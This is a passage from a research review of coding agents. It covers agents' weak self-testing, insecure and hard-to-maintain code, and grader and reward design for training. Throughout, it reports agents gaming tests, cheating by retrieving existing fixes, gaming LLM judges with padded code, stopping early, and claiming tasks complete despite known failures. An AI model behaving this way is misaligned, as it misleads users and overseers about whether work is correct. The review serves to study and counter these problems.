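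In *FEATUREARC*, an agent's own tests gave almost no indication of whether its code was right. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their last tests passing. The requested behaviour worked in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

The new behaviour worked in 54.9% of stages when an agent's checks covered all the listed requirements, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some, but many stages with full coverage still failed. Wang and colleagues looked at 239 failures in which the agent had checked every requirement, seen its tests pass and inherited no earlier error. They attributed 54.4% to faulty logic or a misread specification and 24.3% to a missed case or an incomplete solution. An agent that misreads a requirement will often write the same misreading into its test, so the test passes despite the mistake.

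Someone else's test can mislead an agent in a similar way. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in Django where a command to flush output (send any waiting text immediately) had no effect. The small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the code so that every write flushed the output, but left the flush command itself broken. The project's test writes some text, calls the command, writes again and checks only that a flush happened at some point. The test passed, and the agent reported that it had fixed the bug. The change also made the program crash on output destinations that can't flush, which had worked before. This is a single case, but it shows that an agent can rely on a passing test without checking why it passed.

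### How often do agents notice a problem and leave it?

Wang and colleagues provide the best count of how often agents notice a problem and leave it. When a stage followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. It noticed the error in the other 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. In the remaining 16, fewer than 2% of the stages that followed a failure, it saw the error but did not repair it. In this benchmark, at least, agents missed errors far more often than they noticed and left them.

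Three language models assigned these labels by reading records of the agents' work. A researcher who independently labelled 60 stages agreed with them on 56. One of the three models, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the agents being tested. The labels can reflect only what an agent wrote or did, so an agent that noticed a problem and ignored it without showing that it had noticed would be labelled as having missed it.

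The agents' behaviour also suggests that they didn't suspect their earlier code was wrong. After a failed stage, nine of the ten made only 4% to 18% more tool calls than after a successful one. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its calls on testing in both situations. An agent that knew its earlier code was wrong would presumably have tested it more.

Agents were much more willing to dismiss a warning. They ended 367 stages with a failing test of their own, and in 321 of these they blamed the failure on something unrelated or on an existing fault. They could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but did so in only 23 cases. Some of the dismissals were probably right, because the new behaviour worked in 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test.

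Deliberately gaming tests is a separate behavior, which *ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates by altering tests so that they contradict the specification. A solution that follows the specification must then fail, so any pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set based on real repositories, but only 2.9% in a comparable set of short exercises.

On another set of short exercises, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions, but in only 1% when the instructions told it to stop and report any flawed tests. The model could evidently recognise the contradiction, and what it did about it depended on its instructions.

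Newer models still cheat on some benchmarks. Ma and colleagues cite *ProgramBench* (2026), which flagged 20% to 36% of the stronger models' runs for cheating. We can learn little about the receipt page from such figures, because an agent that overlooks receipts can pass the invoice tests without cheating.

Some practitioners describe behaviour between cheating and failing to notice a problem. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu reports seeing agents reason about which tests an evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy ones and declare the task finished as soon as those passed. The agents were guessing what would count as good enough, which Fu doesn't call reward hacking because they didn't exploit a loophole or tamper with the grader.

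According to Fu, a crude loop that forces the agent to continue improves the results a lot, as do better training examples. If so, the agents could have done better but stopped too soon. Fu also says the problem tends to get worse as models become more capable. These are one person's observations from training and testing large agents, without counts or a comparison group, so they can't show how common the behaviour is.

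Some research Fu cites only partly supports the idea. In one OpenAI experiment, training on capability alone made a model more likely to voice suspicion that it was being tested, from 2% to 20.6% of alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which more closely resemble ordinary coding tasks.

Reasoning about the tests doesn't always lead an agent to neglect everything else. In one run in *Building to the Test*, Claude decided to check what the tests required in order to find "the minimum implementation needed". That run passed all 222 tests, and its demo used the library in all four areas that Ma and colleagues checked.

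## How does agents' code fare on security and upkeep, which requests seldom mention?

Nearly everyone who asks for software wants it to be secure and easy to change, but few people mention either in the request. Security is easier to study than upkeep because researchers can test the finished code by attacking it. They can also add a sentence about security to the prompt and measure how the results change, which helps show whether agents neglect security or can't make the code secure.

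### Code that works but fails under attack

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for Python projects. Vibe coding means describing what a program should do and accepting the agent's code with little review. For each request, the researchers took a project as it was before a known security hole was repaired, removed the whole feature that contained the hole, and had a language model write a request for that feature without mentioning security. A solution has to pass one set of tests for the feature and another that checks for the security hole.

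Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, the best of the 12 combinations of model and harness, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure, so about four in five of the working solutions were insecure.

Newer models write working code more often, but the security of their code has improved much less. The security company Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard that extends SusVibes. In March 2026, the company's *Is AI Coding Safe?* listed GPT-5.4 in Codex at 62.6% for working code and 17.3% for secure code. Uvik's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* gives medians of 72.9% for working code and 14.8% for secure code across 24 entries on the leaderboard. The highest security score was 29.0%, for Claude Fable 5 in the coding tool Cursor.

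Some scores on this leaderboard were too high at first. Compagna (2026) reports in *Recall, Not Reasoning* that agents had found traces of the fix in their workspace or recalled the published patch. The large gap between function and security remained after the scores were corrected.

These figures don't show that agents are less careful than people. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a human programmer first wrote insecurely, so the original human versions would all score zero on security. The benchmark is also weak evidence about ordinary features, most of which probably offer fewer chances to make a serious mistake.

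Agents do much better on tasks that aren't built from past human mistakes, such as those in *BaxBench* (2025). It has 28 scenarios for the server side of a web application, each in 14 programming frameworks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes three new runs of the 28 scenarios. When the prompts didn't mention security, 17 of 26 working programs withstood the attacks in a run that called the model directly, and 16 of 23 and 18 of 24 did so in two runs with an agent. These runs are small, but their success rate of around 70% among working programs is far above the one in five on SusVibes.

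### Six models on 450 tasks

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions describe only what the code should do. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and attack the running program.

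For four of the models, the researchers repeated all the tasks with one extra sentence asking for code that is secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
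| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested | not tested |

The tasks are harder than usual because the selection favoured large projects and vulnerabilities whose fixes had changed many files and lines. Still, all the models had the same tasks, and the best one left a known type of vulnerability in nearly three-quarters of its working code.

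In one task, agents had to restore part of LocalAI, a program that serves AI models. A user can tell the server which file to load. The server should accept only files in its models folder, but the instructions don't mention that limit. All six models wrote code that would read any file the user named, which could expose private data to an outsider. The reference solution adds one check that the file is inside the folder.

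Models did better when the protection was part of writing the code well. The researchers grouped the vulnerabilities by how programmers prevent them. In memory safety tasks, where the remedy is often to check that a list isn't empty or an index isn't too large, 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. The rate was 18.3% for access control, which includes checking whether a user has permission to do something. It fell to 2.4% where the server had to refuse certain addresses, as in the LocalAI task, and 0.7% where it had to withhold information.

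The last two figures rest on only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, and some of those tasks may be unfair. A competent programmer should suspect that a server must not send strangers whatever file they request. But sometimes only the project's owner can decide which details a response may reveal, and then the agent lacks the context.

Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests could cause this pattern, which fits the earlier prediction that such models would protect existing behaviour better than security. But the researchers didn't compare models with different training, and their review of failed attempts points to another cause. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the security hole. A model can learn insecure habits from human code in pretraining, before anyone rewards it for passing tests.

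Other failures seem to come more from a narrow idea of what needs checking. In a task to import settings from uploaded files, Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and corrected the handling of damaged files, but none of the checks used a malicious file. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests.

### Does a reminder help?

As with the warnings in *VIBEPASS*, a large gain from a reminder suggests that a model didn't use the knowledge it had, while a small gain suggests that it lacked the knowledge. On this reading, GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 had neglected security in many tasks, because a one-sentence reminder raised their scores by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points and barely affected whether the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points, which suggests that it didn't know how to make the code secure.

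Most of the problem remained even for the three models that improved with the reminder. Without the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol's gap between working code and secure working code was 64.4 points. Its gain of 21.5 points equals a third of that gap, and the other two models' gains equal about a quarter of theirs. Requests to withhold information or refuse certain addresses still ranked near the bottom.

A general reminder about security doesn't tell the agent which of several hundred lines to worry about. A model may know how to prevent a flaw and still not look in the right place, so the flaws that remain shouldn't all be put down to inability. A more specific hint should help more, but the evidence is mixed. In the *BaxBench* rerun, a prompt designed to match the security tests raised the number of secure programs from 17 of 26 working ones to 23 of 27. On SusVibes, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026)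 either had agents identify the likely type of weakness or gave them the correct answer. Security improved by only about 3 points, and the rate of working code fell by up to 7.

The SusVibes experiments used older models, which may have learned less about security or been worse at meeting two demands at once. Their tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models respond better to hints.

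A successful attack gives an agent more information than a reminder about security does. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which the model that wrote a patch also attacks it before the harness accepts it. Any attack that succeeds goes back to the agent for repair. This raised security in every configuration reported on SusVibes and largely preserved function, so the models could find and repair some of the security holes they had left.

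### Copying a flaw from nearby code

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents often fail to use what they know. The researchers built 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in each pair ask for the same missing code and differ only in whether similar code elsewhere in the repository includes a safety check.

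All five models wrote secure code less often when the neighbouring code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%, and the average drop was 35.4 percentage points. The only test of function was whether the project still compiled, so some of the secure code may not have worked properly. The model, the request and the danger were the same in both versions, so a general inability to write the safety check can't explain the difference.

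A warning not to copy bugs from existing code and a general security reminder each reduced the difference for every model, but neither removed it. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote secure code when the surrounding code was secure, but did so only 68% of the time when it wasn't.

The researchers then asked three of the models, in the same conversation, whether the code they had just written had any bugs. When the code had the flaw, Claude Opus 5.5 identified it in 64.2% of reviews, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%. Before they were asked, Claude Opus 5.5 had warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its closing messages, and the other two never had.

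A fresh session would have been a cleaner test than the same conversation. Sun and colleagues also don't report how often the models raise the same alarm about safe code. If these false alarms are common, part of the recognition rate comes from a tendency to flag code whether or not it is safe.

When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, the explanation in about three-quarters of cases was that the model had followed a similar piece of existing code. Such explanations aren't always reliable, but these agree with what happened when the researchers changed that code.

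Maintainers usually want a change to follow the project's conventions, an expectation included in FrontierCode's rubrics, but they also want it to be secure. These implied requirements conflict when the existing code is insecure. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the existing structure and style, the difference between secure and insecure surrounding code grew for all five models, to between 39 and 55 points. Agents need to recognise when a project's conventions are insecure.

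### What happens when agents extend their own code?

Researchers can judge how easy code is to maintain by measuring how complicated and repetitive it becomes, or by giving an agent more work on the same program and seeing how well it copes. They can't test this with an attack that either succeeds or fails, as they can with security.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does both. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In each problem, an agent writes a program for the first stage, then extends its own code as new requirements arrive. It never sees the tests or the conversation from earlier stages, and it doesn't know what will come next. In one problem, the agent first writes a search tool for Python files and later has to make it support other programming languages. An agent that ties every part of the tool to Python will have to rewrite much of it.

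The measure called structural erosion shows how far a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function and rises with each decision the function makes. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 over 100 lines, and that function has a mass of 200. The program also has eight functions, each with a complexity of 5 over 25 lines, which have a mass of 25 each and 200 in total. Only the first function exceeds 10, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5.

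Now suppose the agent adds a feature to the large function, which grows to 144 lines with a complexity of 30, giving it a mass of 360. Erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64. If the agent had put the feature into four new small functions instead, erosion would have fallen to 200/500, or 0.4.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of needlessly long code. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Orlanski and colleagues also applied them to 473 Python projects.

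| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

None of the 15 models passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the stages.

In a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski describes a circuit-analysis program in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same sorting procedure four times. One copy was a general helper that other parts of the program called nine times, but the model never replaced the three older copies with it. As with the invoice and receipt pages, a bug in the procedure would need fixing in more than one place.

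The comparison with human projects is less fair to agents than it looks. Many of those projects had years of review and maintenance, whereas the agents worked alone under a prompt that told them only to solve the problem. The verbosity score is also based on patterns drawn partly from habits seen in agents' code. Erosion avoids that bias, but it still measures only the code's form, so a high score doesn't prove that the next change will take longer or introduce more bugs.

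The finding that agents' erosion grows about five times as fast deserves particular caution. It compares a stage, in which an agent adds a whole feature, to a commit, a saved change that may be much smaller.

A prompt listing habits to avoid had an effect here too, lowering average erosion by 34% to 58% in the three models that received it, so the models could have avoided much of the untidiness. But the prompt did little to slow the decline from stage to stage, and GPT 5.5 passed all the tests at only 9.2% of the stages with it, compared with 14.8% without. Either the models lack the skill to keep a growing program in order, or one instruction at the start of each stage isn't enough to make them use it.

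### Longer projects

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents much larger pieces of work. Its 69 tasks contain 574 steps, each with a time limit of two to four hours, and every step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. One task takes an interpreter for the programming language Lua through successive versions of the language. Most steps also check that earlier features still work.

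Claude Opus 5.5 did best of nine models, passing 56.8% of its steps but completing the whole task in only 18.5% of its attempts. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any of four attempts.

Even without damage from poor early decisions, those two percentages would differ, because the chances of failure add up over many steps, as with FrontierCode's blockers. If each step independently had a 56.8% chance of success, an agent would complete eight in a row only about 1% of the time. The real figure is much higher because successes and failures cluster. Across all the models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Early mistakes probably explain part of this clustering, but a difficult task will also produce several failures in a row. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have to start some agents from a correct version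 of the earlier work, which they leave for a future study.

In some individual failures, the agent did miss a consequence of its change. In a task to modernise an old application, GPT-6 Astra upgraded one of the application's components without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed it.

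Agents rarely failed because they ran out of time. In 52% of failed steps, they reported the work complete without naming any shortcoming. In another 26%, they named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. In *FEATUREARC*, agents rarely noticed a problem and left it, but that count covered only errors from earlier stages, whereas Zeng and colleagues looked at the step the agent had just done. When an agent reports a gap, the user has a chance to act on it.

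*SWE-CI* (2026) measures upkeep by whether code still works after further changes. Each task starts from an old version of a real project, and the goal is to pass a later version's tests. According to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), in each round an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes requirements, a "programmer" agent changes the code, and the benchmark runs the tests again. Rounds repeat until all the tests pass or the agents reach a limit. The published release has 226 tasks.

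Twenty models from eight providers struggled to maintain the quality of the code, and particularly to avoid regressions, changes that break something that used to work. This fits poorly with the prediction that training on tests should make models good at protecting existing behaviour, although that prediction concerned single changes, and a long series of changes gives an agent more chances to break something. Orlanski and colleagues object that benchmarks of this type begin with a structure that people designed, so agents don't have to build on their own early decisions. The architect also bases its requirements on failing tests, so the programmer has less to foresee about what the project will need.

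### Fixes after the merge

Benchmarks can't show how often such problems cause trouble in real projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later fixes to 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people, all from the same set of popular open-source repositories.

They first searched for bug fixes that a project had merged within 30 days of an earlier change and that changed at least one of the same files. Two people checked a sample to see whether each fix repaired a fault in the earlier change, and a language model judged the rest. In a further check, 90% of the fixes the model had accepted were genuine.

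To compare agents and people fairly, the researchers included only merges from the same period that had a full month of later history. Of the 2,012 merges from agents, 3.68% needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of the 4,063 from people. Within the same repository, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The overall rates differ by about 13 fixes per thousand merges.

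The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' work, while people opened 89.1% of the fixes to human work. A person may have noticed an agent's mistake and asked the agent to fix it, so the first figure doesn't show that agents usually find their own mistakes.

Reviewers influence the result by deciding what to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agents' and people's closed pull requests meant to improve performance, in repositories that had received both. Projects merged 40% of the agents' requests and 79% of the human ones. If other kinds of work are similar, the agents' changes in the follow-up study have passed a stricter selection than people's, and the average change an agent writes is worse than the 1.62 suggests.

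Light review, by contrast, makes agents look worse. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. A fault that gets through for lack of review counts against the agent, even though a reviewer might have caught it in minutes. The odds ratio therefore reflects both the agents and how projects supervise them.

The two groups may also have done different work, because the comparison holds the repository constant but not the type or difficulty of the task. Earlier research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found that agents' pull requests are smaller and touch fewer parts of a project, which should leave less room for mistakes and make agents look better. But if maintainers use agents mainly for new features in fast-changing code, that code will need more fixes no matter who writes it. The agents' pull requests date from December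 2024 to July 2025, so newer models may do better or take on harder work.

The study's method of identifying fixes misses many failures of foresight. If an agent repairs the invoice page and somebody later repairs the receipt page in a different file, the study doesn't count the second repair. It also doesn't count a security hole that nobody finds for a year, or the extra time the next contributor spends working around an awkward design.

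## Can better graders make training reward what tests leave out?

If training rewards only what the grader checks, the obvious remedy is a grader that checks more. It has to be automatic, because nobody can pay a maintainer to read every attempt a model makes during training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team says such a grader should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable grader is cheap enough to judge as many attempts as training needs. A faithful one gives verdicts that reflect what the requester wants, and a robust one stays accurate as the model gets better at finding the grader's weak points.

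The team argues that each common kind of grader meets only two of these demands.

| Grader | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover only a thin layer of what people want | Mostly |
| A language model acting as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model learns to exploit it |
| Expert human review | No | Yes | Yes |

Faithfulness is a matter of degree in the last two rows, as METR found with maintainers and Zhang with judging models.

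A grader that accepts an invoice fix that omits the receipt page isn't faithful enough. This is a different weakness from a lack of robustness, which lets a model trick the grader, and correcting one may do nothing for the other.

### Filtering tasks and watching for cheating

The Qwen team first removed unsuitable tasks, leaving the tests unchanged. A judging agent explores each task's repository, reads the instruction and the tests, and judges whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what it asks for. Against human labels, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91 out of 100 for clarity but 81 for the match between instruction and tests.

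Some mismatches were blatant, such as tests that required a program to reproduce a typo. Bad tasks were also much more common among tasks a Qwen model never solved, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean a task is difficult.

The team then trained a version of its model Qwen-Turbo with and without the filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

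Filtering makes the reward more trustworthy, but it adds no tests. It can help with stated requirements, because the judge may remove a task whose tests ignore half of the instruction. It could do harm with implied requirements. Suppose an issue mentions only invoices, but a hidden test also covers receipts. A strict judge would remove the task as a mismatch, and with it one of the few tests that reward looking for a second instance of the bug. In the earlier worked example, this would lower q, the share of tasks that test the implied requirement. This would happen less often if the judge treated what a competent reader would infer as part of the instruction.

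Cheating needs another remedy, because an agent can pass sound tests dishonestly. The team had already cleaned the repositories' histories and cut off the network where tasks didn't need it, but Qwen-Turbo still retrieved material from the existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. Of those attempts, 72.3% passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts, so the reward favoured them.

The team therefore added a monitor that checks the full record of each attempt, including commands, network requests and edited files, for suspicious patterns such as opening the original pull request. A match reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches recent attempts for new tricks and adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns.

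| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Hacked passes, no monitor | Hacked passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The ordinary test score counts both kinds of pass, and it fell from 68.8% to 61.1% on average. By that score the monitored model looks worse, although it solved about 50% more tasks without a detected shortcut. However, the monitor's own list defines what counts as a hack, so any trick the monitor missed would appear in the table as a clean pass.

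None of this rewards thoroughness. An agent that fixes only the invoice page, runs the tests and stops has done nothing suspicious, and it passes without penalty.

### Judging web pages and whole programs

The team looked beyond tests for web pages because code can run without an error and still produce overlapping text or a button that doesn't work. One judge read the source code and screenshots and scored them against a checklist averaging 25.9 items per task. Functional items made up 37.7% of the checklist, and the rest covered content, visual quality, layout, ease of use and technical matters. People who request a web page seldom state all of these requirements, so this kind of grader can check ones that are only implied.

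The judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human evaluators, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91 for its two underlying models. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, which is low even if ties count as a third verdict. Training depends more on the individual comparisons, because it assigns credit by comparing attempts at the same task.

The models in training also learned to game judges that only read code and looked at screenshots. They wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores.

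The team responded by building a judge that uses the page. A planning model reads the page's structure and the checklist, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a menu or filling in a form. A program carries out these actions in a real browser and records what happens, and a judging model scores the recording and the source code. Training with this reward produced higher test scores than training with the static judges, and code length stayed stable. In a separate trial, the team had the judge pick the best of four attempts at each task and trained an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the attempts it chose. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

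This judge does address omitted requirements, but it misses faults triggered by a button that the planner left out. About 92% of the checklist also concerns what a visitor sees or does, so little of it can cover how easy the code is to change.

Programs built from scratch are harder to judge because a specification leaves most of the design open and no fixed set of tests fits every design. For these programs, the team used an agent that turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the code base, runs its own tests and gives an overall score.

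Early versions of this agent approved code after only reading it, without running anything. Some fixed the program's bugs before grading it, or dismissed a failing test by calling the program's behavior an acceptable alternative. Better instructions helped the agent pick the best of up to four programs for the same task. It chose one with the highest score on the project's original tests 57.9% of the time with the first revised prompt and 67.4% with the fourth. A fifth prompt with more rules lowered the figure to 59.6%.

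The team then used an evaluator like this to select examples for training Qwen 3.6 Turbo.

| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Evaluator's selection | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All, without selection | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Selection was worth about two points, less than the benefit of simply using all the data.

An inspecting agent could in principle catch problems that tests omit, since it can write a new test for a weakness specific to one program. The team's measurements can't show whether it does, because they score the agent by its agreement with each project's original tests. If the agent marked a program down for a real fault that those tests missed, the comparison would count that as an error.

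### From a rubric to a reward

To judge implied requirements, a grader needs to read the repository too. Gerek and colleagues have an agent explore the project as it stood before the change and write a rubric for the task. The agent never sees the reference solution. It learns only the number of changed lines, L, which sets the approximate number of criteria, N:

N = 8 + L/12, rounded, up to a maximum of 60

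A fix that changes 120 lines therefore gets about 18 criteria. Each has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). The criteria cover which parts of the code the patch changes, whether it meets the issue's requirements, whether it causes collateral damage and how the program will behave. The agent is instructed to write only criteria that any correct solution can meet.

A second model then reads the issue and the patch, without running anything, and marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Here is an invented rubric for the invoice bug.

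| Criterion | Weight | Narrow repair | Thorough repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice dates come out right | 3 | Met | Met |
| Totals and tax stay the same | 3 | Met | Met |
| The receipt page no longer has the same fault | 2 | Not met | Met |
| The patch contains no unrelated edits | 1 | Met | Met |
| The patch includes a test for the date | 1 | Met | Met |
| Score | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

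Gerek and colleagues use the score to measure patches, not to train models, but a developer could easily turn it into a reward by giving failing code 0 and passing code its rubric score. In the earlier group of eight attempts, the three narrow repairs would then get 0.8 each, the thorough one 1.0 and the four failures 0. The average would be 0.425, so each narrow repair would get a credit of +0.375 and the thorough one +0.575. Training would now favour the attempt that also fixed receipts over the narrow repairs.

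The advantage survives the cost penalty from the earlier example, because the receipt criterion is worth 0.2 and the extra work costs only 0.1. But that is true only where the rubric mentions receipts. If a share p of rubrics include the second page, thoroughness pays on average when

0.2 × p > 0.1, that is, when p > 0.5

With hidden tests the threshold was only 0.1, because failing one test lost the whole reward. A rubric that gives partial credit therefore has to mention the second page far more often than hidden tests would have to cover it. Making the criterion a blocker, as FrontierCode does, returns the threshold to 0.1.

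Rubrics can also cover defects that don't affect a program's output. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, for example, a judge can see from the patch whether every line goes through the helper.

A rubric lists only what its author foresaw, and if the author is a model much like the one in training, both may overlook the receipt page. Maintainers would probably foresee more, but FrontierCode's maintainers needed days for each task, whereas an automatic rubric costs about 25 cents and each verdict about half a cent. A grader that reads a patch without running it also misses faults that appear only when the program runs.

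Gerek and colleagues checked their rubric scores on 7,291 patches for SWE-bench Verified. When comparing a patch that passed the tests with one that failed on the same task, the rubric scored the passing patch higher about 83% of the time. As with Qwen's evaluator, this agreement shows that the rubric can replace tests, but not that it can detect problems the tests miss.

The method is adapted from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which describes training as a natural next step. The paper also reports that some automatically generated criteria are redundant, too specific or in conflict with the tests. If used in a reward, an overly specific criterion would teach the model to copy incidental behaviour.

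### Training on quality as well as tests

The closest published test of a quality reward comes from Xiaomi. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, trained the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash with 16 attempts at each task. In one run, all passing attempts at a task got equal credit. In the other, a grading agent compared the attempts, ran checks where it needed to and ranked the ones that had passed. Each passing attempt then received

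credit = (1 − r) × f / f̄

where r is the share of attempts that passed, f is a quality factor between 0.2 and 1, and f̄ is the average factor among the passing attempts. The formula moves credit from worse solutions to better ones without changing the total.

Take the eight attempts at the invoice bug again. Four pass, and each of those would normally get +0.5. If the grader gives the thorough repair a factor of 1 and the three narrow ones 0.85, their credits become about +0.56 and +0.48. But the grader might also score the narrow repairs higher, because its criteria favour both complete coverage of the required behaviour and small changes that stay within the task. This kind of quality reward therefore teaches the model to follow the grader's interpretation of scope. If the grader treats receipts as out of scope and swaps the factors, the thorough repair gets about +0.44 and the narrow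 ones +0.52.

After 28 training steps, the model trained with the quality ranking solved 62.2% of DeepSWE tasks, compared with 50.2% for the model trained with the plain reward. Much of that gap arose because the plain-reward model's score fell from 58.5% at step 20, as its attempts grew so long that more of them hit the length limit. The model trained with the ranking peaked at 63.4%, about five points above the plain-reward model's score at step 20. The ranking therefore improved performance on hidden tests, partly by keeping training stable.

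Claude Opus 5 also compared the two models' solutions to 30 tasks without knowing which model had written them. It gave the version trained on quality an average of 4.03 out of 5 and the other 3.70. It used the same five criteria as the training grader, so this shows that the model learned what the grader rewarded, but maintainers might see a smaller or larger difference. The model improved most clearly in being precise, keeping changes small and avoiding side effects. The comparison included no separate count of requirements that the agents had overlooked.

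Better judgement also can't help if none of the 16 attempts repairs the receipt page, because the grader then has no thorough solution to rank first. Grading is also slow. With Claude Opus 5 as the grader, each group took about 2,000 seconds, which Dong and colleagues cut to about 600 by training their own grader. Their largest runs generate about 25,000 attempts for each update of the model, although not all of these are for coding tasks.

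Other teams have used rubrics to reward good working habits. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model compare several next actions at each step and keep the best one, using a rubric that covered whether the agent followed a sensible workflow, gathered useful information, planned ahead and avoided errors. They then trained a 36-billion-parameter model on the resulting attempts that passed the tests. It solved 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.6% after training on attempts selected by tests alone and 28.0% before either kind of training. Better habits may lead an agent to notice more, but this rubric gives no credit for meeting an extra requirement.

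*SWE-TRACE* (2026) comes closer to this. It uses a separate rubric for each issue, which can include a property of the program that the edit must preserve. But the rubrics can also reward staying within a reasonable number of steps, which discourages an agent from searching for the same bug elsewhere.

A rubric can also miss what the tests miss. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao and colleagues use rubrics to score unfinished attempts, so the attempts don't have to be completed. A strong model writes each rubric by comparing earlier attempts that passed with ones that failed, and the researchers keep a new version only if it predicts the test results better. Training on these scores gave a success rate of 51.6%, compared with 49.7% for training on test results, and used about half as many tokens. The two kinds of reward agreed on which of two attempts was better only about 60% to 65% of the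 time. But fitting the rubrics to tests that don't check the receipt page gave them no information about it.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) rewards agents both for producing a correct patch and for verifying their work well. On 270 held-out tasks, agents trained with the full method solved 43.0% on the first attempt, compared with 39.6% for agents rewarded only for correctness, a difference of about nine tasks. A measure of verification precision rose more, from 28.5% to 41.7%. *SWE Atlas* and *FEATUREARC* both found that agents trusted their own poor tests, a weakness this method addresses.

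Apart from Dong and colleagues' comparison of 30 tasks, these training experiments measure success mainly with hidden tests. They suggest that richer rewards help models pass more tests, but provide little evidence on whether the code has fewer faults that tests don't cover.

### Can a pass-or-fail reward teach mergeable work?

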